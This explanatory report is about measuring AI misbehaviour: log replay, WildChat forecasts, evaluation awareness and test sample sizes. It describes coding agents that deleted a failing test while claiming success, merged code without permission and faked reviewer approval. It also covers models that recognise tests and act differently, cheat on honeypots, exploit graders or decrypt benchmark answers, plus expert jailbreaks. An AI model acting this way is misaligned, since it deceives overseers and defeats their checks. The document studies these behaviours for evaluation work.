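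With these improvements, replaying GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4 gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. This check is necessary, but it's easier than forecasting the behaviour of a new model, which may call tools the old one never used. The paper gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 on these tasks but gives no live rates to compare them with. The sample included only tasks for which OpenAI had a full record of the code.

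OpenAI has kept using the method. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

### Can outsiders use WildChat instead?

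Few people outside a large AI company have a million recent conversations to replay. The obvious substitute is WildChat, a set of conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The version OpenAI tested has a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) randomly sampled about 100,000 of these chats and had five OpenAI models each write a new final answer. They graded the answers in 19 categories and compared the results with rates from live ChatGPT use. The models had the same safeguards in both cases, so the rates describe the model and its safeguards together.

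The correlation with live rates was 0.65, and forecasts for the three most recent models were off by about threefold on average. About 95% of all forecasts were within 11-fold of the live rate. This is surprisingly accurate for forecasts based on conversations that were two to three years old. Williams and colleagues used three models and slightly different categories, and they report an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations.

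Even with an error this large, an outsider can tell common failures from rare ones. If the estimate from WildChat is 30 cases per 100,000, the true rate could well be 10 or 90, but it probably isn't 1,000. It's harder to tell whether a new release is worse than the last, because most changes between releases are smaller than the error. Of the 27 changes in disallowed content that OpenAI measured, 23 were less than threefold. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

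WildChat can also reveal failures that didn't exist when people wrote the prompts. GPT-5.1 was the first model to show calculator hacking, and it did so about as often on WildChat prompts as in live use.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, although that reasoning helps show whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, understandably, since an answer that hides doubt looks like a confident one.

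WildChat is worst at predicting agent-related behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll count six of their categories as agent-related, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. They report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. This figure can't refer to the same kind of error as the others, because the eight categories with an average error of only 3.6-fold include these six. But a second measure, which allows for chance in rare events, also showed significantly worse forecasts for the six.

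The likely reason is that WildChat contains few long tasks that use tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll could compare these forecasts only with ChatGPT. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has far more agent tasks, so forecasts from WildChat might be even less accurate there.

### Why WildChat and Petri rank models alike

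Synthetic conversations may work just as well as real logs if the aim is to rank models rather than estimate rates. Anthropic's Petri tool writes multi-turn conversations that look nothing like ordinary chat and are designed to bring out serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight.

Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned, without a list of what to look for. Eleven of the models had published Petri scores, although the researchers had to infer some model names from release dates.

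They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

It was 0.973, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. One is that models differ in some general tendency to behave safely, which shows in everyday chat as well as in Petri's extreme scenarios. If so, WildChat would give useful information about serious risks, even though its users rarely create them.

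The other possibility is that ordinary failures largely determine Petri's overall score. A model that makes things up, follows instructions badly or complies too readily will lose points in any conversation, including one about sabotage. In that case both methods measure general quality, and their agreement gives little information about rare, serious misbehaviour.

Release dates may also explain part of the agreement. Both sets of scores show a similar trend over time, so sorting the models by release date alone might produce much of the same ranking. Comparing models released in the same month would be a better test, but there are too few of them here.

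Another weakness is that the judge is an OpenAI model and might rate answers from other OpenAI models too highly. The researchers repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

Whichever explanation is right, the result is about models and may not hold for detectors. A model that makes careless errors in one kind of conversation probably makes them in many others, but the rankings of fifteen detectors on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated.

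### Real coding sessions from two sources

Logs of coding agents could fill some of the gap that WildChat leaves. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), an analysis of 8,600 real sessions. Some came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce staff's own use of coding agents. The analysis looked for overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, where an agent weakens a check on its work without permission.

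In one session, a user asked an agent to update a set of software tests. The agent couldn't get one test to work, so it deleted it and reported that it had updated the tests successfully. In other sessions, agents added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

A language model judged each session using detailed rules. Claude Fable drafted the rules from short descriptions and labelled examples, and people revised them. The judge marked a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to a live product.

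| Log | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
| Transluce's own sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

Both logs contain real work, and the same rules applied to both, but their rates of severe monitor evasion differ by more than chance can explain. No severe monitor evasion was found in 3,671 of Transluce's sessions. If those sessions were independent, the true rate is below about 0.08% with 95% confidence, which is less than a twentieth of the rate in SWE-chat.

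The models, users and tasks all differed, so it's hard to say what caused the gap. Transluce's staff study agent misbehaviour for a living and may give clearer instructions or supervise their agents more closely. Some projects may also lack a review process for an agent to evade. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

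Real logs from one product don't necessarily represent how people use another. A company using SWE-chat to estimate severe monitor evasion would expect about 19 cases per 1,000 sessions, while a company with sessions like Transluce's would probably see none. OpenAI could tell how far off WildChat is because it had private traffic to compare it with, but nobody seems to have published a similar check for SWE-chat.

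These rates also aren't comparable with those from ChatGPT, where GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work in 0.26% of answers. A coding session can contain hundreds of steps, each giving the agent another chance to misbehave, and Transluce's percentages include only severe cases.

### What is missing from the logs

Even a company's own logs leave out some of its users. OpenAI replayed only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may discuss more sensitive subjects. WildChat probably has a stronger bias of this kind, because everyone in it agreed to have their conversations published.

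OpenAI also excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through its programming interface, which other companies use to build their own products. Someone planning a crime might well choose a Temporary Chat. Attached files can hide indirect injections, and other companies' products have their own system prompts and tools. The ChatGPT forecasts therefore give little information about many of the applications that prompt-injection defences protect.

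The defences already in place also affect what ends up in a log. A user whose request is blocked may rephrase it, give up or lose their account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 in every 100,000 messages would be requests for phishing emails without a filter, but the current filter has discouraged most of the users who send them, leaving only 10 such requests. A developer who replays the log through a new model without the filter will see how the model handles those 10. If the developer then releases the model without the filter and the other users return, there will be five times as many phishing requests as the developer forecast.

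The old defences also affect the prefixes. If the old model refused a request earlier in the conversation, the new model receives that refusal in its input and may be more likely to refuse as well. Williams and colleagues measured how much the change in prompts from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 affected their forecasts, but not how much OpenAI's existing defences had shaped the prompts.

Samples of real conversations are often too small to include very rare behaviour. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million.

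Oversampling risky conversations could help. An operator could divide its logged conversations into risky and ordinary ones, replay a far larger share of the risky ones, and then weight each group's results by its share of real traffic. This works only if the operator can tell in advance which conversations are risky, and if the log contains some of the prompts that cause the failure. Oversampling can't reveal a failure that depends on a tool the old model didn't have.

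To protect privacy, OpenAI automatically removed identifying details from conversations before replaying them. This may matter little for a question about chemistry, but more for a request to find out where a particular person lives. OpenAI also published only overall rates, so outsiders can't read the conversations to check whether they agree with the grader.

One alternative is to let outsiders work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week project in which its staff will work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

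## What happens when a model can tell a test prompt from a real one?

Replaying real conversations keeps each kind of prompt in realistic proportion and gives the new model prompts that look real. Realistic-looking prompts matter when the defence is the model's own training, because the model may infer from a prompt that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and act differently than it would with a customer.

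Separate detectors have a simpler version of this problem, since they can learn to recognise a dataset instead of an attack. But a small detector only scores the text, while a modern language model can reason at length about who wrote a prompt, what they hope to see, and whether anyone will check the answer.

If a model can tell test prompts from real ones, unrepresentative prompts cause a second problem. A test made of blunt one-line requests for malware already gives little information about attackers who word their requests differently. If the blunt wording also lets the model recognise the test, the result may not even show how the model would answer a real user who sent the same request.

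### How often GPT-5.2 recognised a test

As part of their work on Deployment Simulation, Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in live ChatGPT conversations, in replayed ones and in six groups of traditional tests. GPT-5.2 produced the answers in every case. The researchers used three measures:

- **Detection when asked.** A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the whole conversation and classified it as real use or an evaluation.
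- **Stated awareness.** A monitor read the model's written reasoning and looked for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended.
- **Metagaming.** Another monitor looked for reasoning about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, define this as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the scenario, such as how a hidden grader will score the answer.

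| Source of the conversations | Judged an evaluation when asked | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for gaming the score | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100.00% | 0.000% | 29.06% |
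| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0.000% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0.000% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0.000% | 16.91% |

GPT-5.2 recognised private tests almost as reliably as public ones, so it can't mainly have been relying on having seen the questions before. In its reasoning, it cited obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real prompts mistaken for tests mostly came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork, and such prompts do resemble tests.

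The first column shows what GPT-5.2 can work out when someone asks it and shows it the finished answer, not the model's reasoning when it wrote that answer. The other two columns come closer to showing that reasoning, but they miss anything the model didn't write down.

The rates for replayed and live conversations are reassuringly close, but a model might still be able to tell the two apart. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to separate real use from evaluations in general. A model that knew how replays work might look for different clues, especially in an agent's simulated tool outputs, which OpenAI at first struggled to make convincing.

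The comparison also leaves out AdvBench, AgentDojo and the other standard sets of harmful requests and injections. Their stock phrases are probably easy to recognise, as are synthetic prompts that all have the same length and tone, but these results don't show how easy.

### Recognising a test without acting on it

A test result is still valid if the model recognises the test but behaves exactly as it would in real use. For this reason, *a framework for eval awareness* separates whether the model is aware of the test from whether it behaves differently in deployment.

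A simple calculation shows how the two combine. Let a be the share of prompts that a model takes for tests, f₁ its failure rate on those prompts, and f₂ its failure rate on the rest. Its overall failure rate is

a f₁ + (1 − a) f₂.

If the prompts are otherwise equally difficult, the failure rate in a test minus the failure rate in live use is

(a_test − a_live)(f₁ − f₂).

Suppose a model classified prompts as tests as often as GPT-5.2 did when asked, and failed on 1% of the prompts it classified as tests and 10% of the rest. Its failure rate would be about 1% on a traditional test and about 9.5% in live use. If the two failure rates were swapped, it would fail about 10% of the time on the test and about 1.5% in live use. In both cases, the failure rate on replayed conversations would be within 0.03 percentage points of the live rate, because the model would classify replayed conversations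 as tests about as often as live ones.

These failure rates are invented, and the gap would be much smaller for a model that rarely thinks about tests unless asked. But the formula shows that a developer can't tell from high awareness alone whether a test result is too good or too bad. That depends on whether f₁ is lower or higher than f₂.

### Awareness can raise or lower a score

Early evidence suggested that awareness of being tested made models look safer. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from Apollo Research, describes an experiment that removed reasoning about being in an evaluation from a model's written thoughts. Covert behaviour increased, so at least some of the good behaviour in the original test had depended on the model recognising the test.

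Recognising a test of ability can also inflate a model's score on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model recognised BrowseComp, the set of difficult web-search puzzles, and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way does not measure how well the model searches the web for a user.

Other models behave worse when they detect that a scenario is artificial. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* (2026), an essay on alignment, describes research at Google DeepMind in which Gemini acted unethically more often when it read a scenario as a puzzle or a test of its abilities. In one case, it treated blackmailing a character as the puzzle's intended solution. A developer who took this result at face value would probably overestimate how readily Gemini blackmails people.

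*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) finds a similar split in how Qwen3-32B, an open model, responds to FORTRESS, the set of harmful requests that experts wrote. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. Some of this gap could arise because milder requests look more like tests of ability, but treating both kinds of reasoning as the same "awareness" would hide it.

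A model can recognise a safety test and still draw the wrong conclusion. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model might recognise an alignment test but decide that it rewards obeying every instruction, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous one. They followed OpenAI's o3 through capabilities-focused training, before any safety training. Stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests, yet in many of these tests the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high.

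### Agents in tests and in production

In November 2026, Hsu and Arnesen directly compared each model's success rate in an evaluation with its success rate on comparable production decisions. They studied agents on long tasks in which something relevant to safety comes up, such as a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and the agent has to decide how to respond. For example, if an evaluation tested whether an agent respects a restriction or works around it, the comparable production decisions would be ones where an agent faced the same choice.

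All six models did worse in the evaluations, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing.

Decisions matched this way may still differ in difficulty. People who write safety tests usually try to make the wrong choice tempting, so some of the gap could come from the test cases being harder rather than from the model recognising them as tests.

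The second part of the study avoids this problem by changing what the agent is told about the evaluation. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate. Naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions. The success rate therefore seems to depend on what the agent thinks the test is for, which fits the results for Gemini and Qwen. The experiment shows that stated objectives can change test scores, but it does not measure how much of the gap with production comes from the agents' own guesses.

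Telling an agent the correct objective of a test isn't an easy way to fix the test. An agent that knows the test is about respecting restrictions has been reminded to respect them, and real users seldom give that reminder.

A smaller experiment on Anthropic's newest public model gave a different result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line cut the rate only from 57% to 53%.

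This doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding. The added line says that the benchmark measures behaviour, so it reveals part of the objective as well as the existence of a test. Peralice also did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and used the wording that had looked most telling in earlier experiments.

The effect could distort comparisons between models. On peralice's unfinished set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable exploited flawed scoring in an ordinary coding task, and peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. A company that compared the two only on honeypots might expect a difference in honesty that it wouldn't see in its own work.

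### What the figures for Mythos 5.2 mean

According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has more permissive safeguards. Two figures for its evaluation awareness differ widely.

According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported a high awareness score for 43% of the transcripts in its automated behavioural audit. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator reviews each transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means no sign of awareness. Scores of 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak, or that awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model does. Only scores of 6 or more count as high, and they require internal evidence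 that connects awareness to a concrete choice.

The second comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A third measure, from Apollo Research, is how often a model writes that it is being tested. Forkast, a news site, gives Apollo's results for two OpenAI models.

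| Model | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | 43% of transcripts | Internal activity connects awareness to a choice |
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release (AISI) | 96% of cases | The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation |
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint (Apollo) | 43% of samples | The model stated awareness of an alignment evaluation |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Apollo) | 16% of samples | The model stated awareness of an alignment evaluation |

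The two 43% figures match by coincidence. The Mythos figures can both be correct, since a model could consider the possibility of a test in nearly every case and act on it in fewer than half. The organisations also used different scenarios, and more artificial ones would presumably arouse more suspicion. So the difference between 43% and 96% doesn't show that the pre-release version was more aware than the released one, or that either organisation measured badly.

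Cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The 43% figure implies that awareness often affected the model's choices, but it could have led the model either to behave more carefully or to treat the scenario as harmless fiction. If it mostly made the model more careful, the audit makes the model look safer than it is. Cheema also complains that confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear even how common awareness was.

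Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested and rerunning the same scenarios would give a more direct estimate. Anthropic has at least some experience with this, since its system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness. The result would still need careful interpretation, because suppressing one internal signal may affect other parts of the model's reasoning.

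### Why hiding the test is difficult

Relying on what models write about tests is risky. One of OpenAI's alignment tests tempts the model to falsify a log. Between late in o3's capabilities training and the released model, metagaming on this test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. The same doubt applies to the drop from 43% to 16% in Apollo's figures.

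The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026) lists three remedies: make tests resemble deployment, keep information about tests out of training data, and suppress test awareness inside the model. Adding realistic detail may not be enough to make a test resemble deployment. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) examined open models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. Filling a test inbox with convincing emails may therefore not help much if no employer would give an agent the task being tested.

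In the same research, removing system prompt instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness, even in capable models. If an operator's product uses such instructions, removing them for a test would mean testing a different application from the one customers use.

*Deployment Awareness* argues that a misaligned model could behave well by default and misbehave only when confident that it was in deployment. Such a model would pass every test that lacked signs of real use, even if it never recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI has looked for a related kind of reasoning, metagaming, in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT answers and about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that none of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment.

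## How much can a team claim from its test prompts, and how should it choose them?

Even if a model responds to test prompts exactly as it would to real requests, a good result may be luck, because a small sample of prompts can easily miss a failure that would happen every day on a heavily used product.

### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose a defence fails on a share p of some kind of prompt, and a team tests it on n independent prompts of that kind. The chance that it passes all of them is

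(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. With any higher failure rate, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely. Taking natural logarithms gives

n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

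For AdvBench's 520 prompts, this gives Kaur's limit of about 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the limit to 0.14%, or one in 701. The limit applies only to the distribution the prompts came from, as with the email assistant and its calendar invitations.

A defence that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520 test prompts. Kaur calls this false certification. If a product received 50,000 requests of the same kind every month, that defence would fail on about 50 of them. The team would need about 3,000 test prompts to reduce the chance of a clean result to 5%.

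A team that finds no failures in this case can correctly report that the failure rate is probably below 0.57%, since the true rate is 0.1%. It misleads customers if it reports only that it found no failures and lets them conclude that there are none.

### Why near-duplicates count for less

The rule of three assumes that every prompt is a separate piece of evidence. But test sets often contain groups of similar prompts, such as paraphrases of one request or one attack template with different goals. A defence that handles one prompt in a group will probably handle the others, so the group provides less evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts would.

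Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each group has m prompts, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0, the similarity doesn't matter. If ρ is 1, the prompts in a group always pass or fail together, so each group counts as one prompt.

With groups of 10 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. A set of 520 prompts gives about as much information as 274 independent ones, so a test with no failures puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.1% instead of 0.57%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group.

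The effect can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured it on MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. The standard error was 1.88 times as large as it would be for 2,500 unrelated questions, so the test was only about as precise as one with 700 unrelated questions. A team that translates 250 attacks into ten languages should probably expect a similar loss of precision. The translations are still useful for finding languages in which the defence is weak.

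A team can't estimate the correlation, ρ, from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. It can't get an error margin by resampling the results either, because every resample also has a failure rate of zero. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups of related prompts, which is the right approach when there are some failures but has the same problem when there are none. The team has to estimate ρ from an earlier test that had failures, or assume a cautiously high value.

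### Failure rates too low for a benchmark to certify

An upper limit doesn't show whether a result should change anyone's mind. To work that out, Kaur compares an unsafe system, which fails at rate p, with an acceptable one, which fails half as often. A clean result multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2).

The table shows how many independent prompts a team needs at different failure rates. The first row uses the false-certification formula, and the other rows use the formula for the odds.

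| What a clean result should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of "unsafe" halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Odds cut to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds cut to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If N is the largest number of prompts a team can afford and τ is the factor by which it wants to multiply the odds, the lowest failure rate it can usefully test for is about

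2 log(1/τ) / N.

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical maximum. With that many, a team can even halve the odds only if the failure rate it is worried about is at least 1.4 in 100,000, or about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that below this rate, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

Halving the odds is a weak standard. Someone who starts with even odds that a system is unsafe would still be left with a one-in-three chance that it is. Kaur derives a stricter standard from how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, the test has to cut those odds to a hundredth. With 100,000 prompts, the boundary is then about one in 11,000.

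The boundary depends less on what counts as acceptable. If the acceptable system never failed, the required numbers in the last three rows would fall by half.

By the same calculation, a run with one failure can still lower the odds that a system is unsafe when failures are common enough. Suppose an unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to about a fourteenth of what they were. A run with one failure cuts them to about a seventh, because an unsafe system would typically fail about five times. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run lowers the odds by only 23%, and one failure raises them by 54%.

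### Showing that one system is safer than another

Developers often claim that a new model is safer than the last one. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) explains that such a claim means the model scored better on a set of tests, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests.

Kaur calculates that such comparisons need more prompts than most public tests have. If the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%, a team needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. So a test can be large enough to put a useful limit on one model's failure rate but too small to show that another model is better.

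These figures assume a separate sample of prompts for each model. Miller recommends giving both models the same prompts and analysing the difference in their scores on each one. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of prompts would. The method helps less if the two models fail on different prompts.

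Anthropic describes a safety test as a check of whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. Its examples include people who want to cause harm and people with good reasons for asking risky questions, such as what the right dose of a drug is. This is a wider scope than that of HarmBench, whose developers removed many requests with legitimate uses. But a failure rate on specific inputs doesn't show how often a product will fail unless the team also knows how often such inputs arrive.

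### Reweighting results for one application

A team that knows roughly what kinds of prompts its application receives can often adjust a test result to match its own traffic. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.2% of short questions and 4% of pasted documents. The team can calculate the overall false-positive rate by multiplying each rate by that type of prompt's share of the traffic and adding the results.

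| Where the detector runs | Short questions | Pasted documents | Overall false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided test set | 50% | 50% | 2.1% |
| Customer-service chatbot | 90% | 10% | 0.58% |
| Contract-review tool | 20% | 80% | 3.24% |

The test set's 2.1% is far too high for the chatbot and too low for the contract tool. Neither operator has to run the test again if the tester published the two error rates separately. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) also proposes that benchmarks come with scores weighted for a few typical uses.

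Reweighting works only if the test set includes every kind of input that the application receives. This is one of two conditions that *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) sets out for statistical studies in general. If the contract tool also receives spreadsheets and the test contained none, no choice of weights can supply the error rate on spreadsheets.

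The error rate for each kind of prompt must also be the same in the application as in the test, which is often not the case when the kinds are broad. One detector in PIDS-Bench flagged no medical texts but about a quarter of the texts from a human-rights court, and a tester could easily have put both in a category called "professional documents".

Narrower categories make the second condition more plausible but leave fewer prompts in each. If the 4% for documents came from two false alarms in 50 documents, the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 14%. The contract tool's overall rate could then be between 0.4% and 11%, however many short questions the test contained, so the next day of labelling would be better spent on documents.

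Reweighting can also change which detector is best. A second detector that flagged 1% of both kinds of input would be worse for the chatbot and much better for the contract tool. Reweighting doesn't always change the ranking, though. When *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the subjects in MMLU, the general-knowledge test, the models' scores changed but their ranking didn't, probably because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others. This is much less true of detectors across different kinds of text.

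A weighted average can be misleading for attacks, because attackers choose how often each kind of attack occurs. If a detector misses 5% of attacks in English and 60% of those in another language, an operator should plan for a 60% miss rate, even if almost all attacks so far have been in English.

### Which prompts support which claim

A team usually wants to make several claims about a defence, and no single source of prompts supports all of them.

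| What the team wants to claim | Prompts to use |
|---|---|
| The filter rarely blocks ordinary customers | A random sample of the application's own recent traffic |
| The defence resists skilled attackers | New attacks, adapted to this defence |
| The detector works on unfamiliar data | Whole sources kept out of training and threshold-setting |
| The model handles a rare harm correctly | Cases that experts or a language model wrote |
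| An update hasn't broken anything | The same fixed set as last time |

An application's own traffic is the best source for measuring false alarms, but measuring detection rates on it requires labels for the harmful conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after responding. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful.

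The 78% measures agreement with the other classifier, so it leaves out any misuse that classifier missed. Such misuse exists, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

Rare harms are hard to find in real traffic. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week, or about five, contained requests that broke its election rules. Anthropic needs 300 such requests to put an upper limit of 1% on a failure rate. Paying people to write them would be much easier than searching the roughly 15 million conversations needed to find that many at the same rate.

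To test resistance to attackers, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends using the strongest attack that the relevant adversary could plausibly manage within a stated budget. An attack that is too weak only shows resistance to simple prompting, while too generous a budget can exaggerate the risk. OpenAI's example is the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.5, in which expert attackers found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a program that applied the jailbreak automatically over many turns.

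The sample size in such tests is smaller than the number of messages sent. Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert as a single trial if each message builds on the last answer. For a second trial, the team has to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first attempt. If five independent experts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that another similar expert would succeed is still 45%.

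Kaur also recommends a positive control, a system known to be vulnerable that the same attackers try to break. If they can't break the control either, their failure to break the real defence is weak evidence that the defence is safe. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such systems but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company wanted an internal method that found jailbreaks of its chemical- and biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. It compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons filters between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. Automation makes it cheaper to repeat an attack campaign, but repeated runs of the same program may all miss the same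 weakness.

A team can check whether a detector works on unfamiliar data by leaving one dataset at a time out of training and testing on it, as Fomin did. Outsiders can do this only if the developer discloses the training data. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep test prompts under controlled access, and that testers report results on paraphrases and on new families of attacks alongside the main score.

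### What a report should disclose about its prompts

Readers need some basic facts about the test to make any of these corrections. Kaur looked through nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to adjust for similar prompts.

Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the 95% range for the harmful rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic generated five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

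A report on a defence should therefore include:

- where the prompts came from, when the team collected them, and how it chose them from the source
- what the team removed, such as long prompts, other languages, duplicates or cases that annotators disagreed about
- who or what labelled the prompts, and how often the labels turned out to be wrong in a check
- the number of prompts and failures for each kind of input
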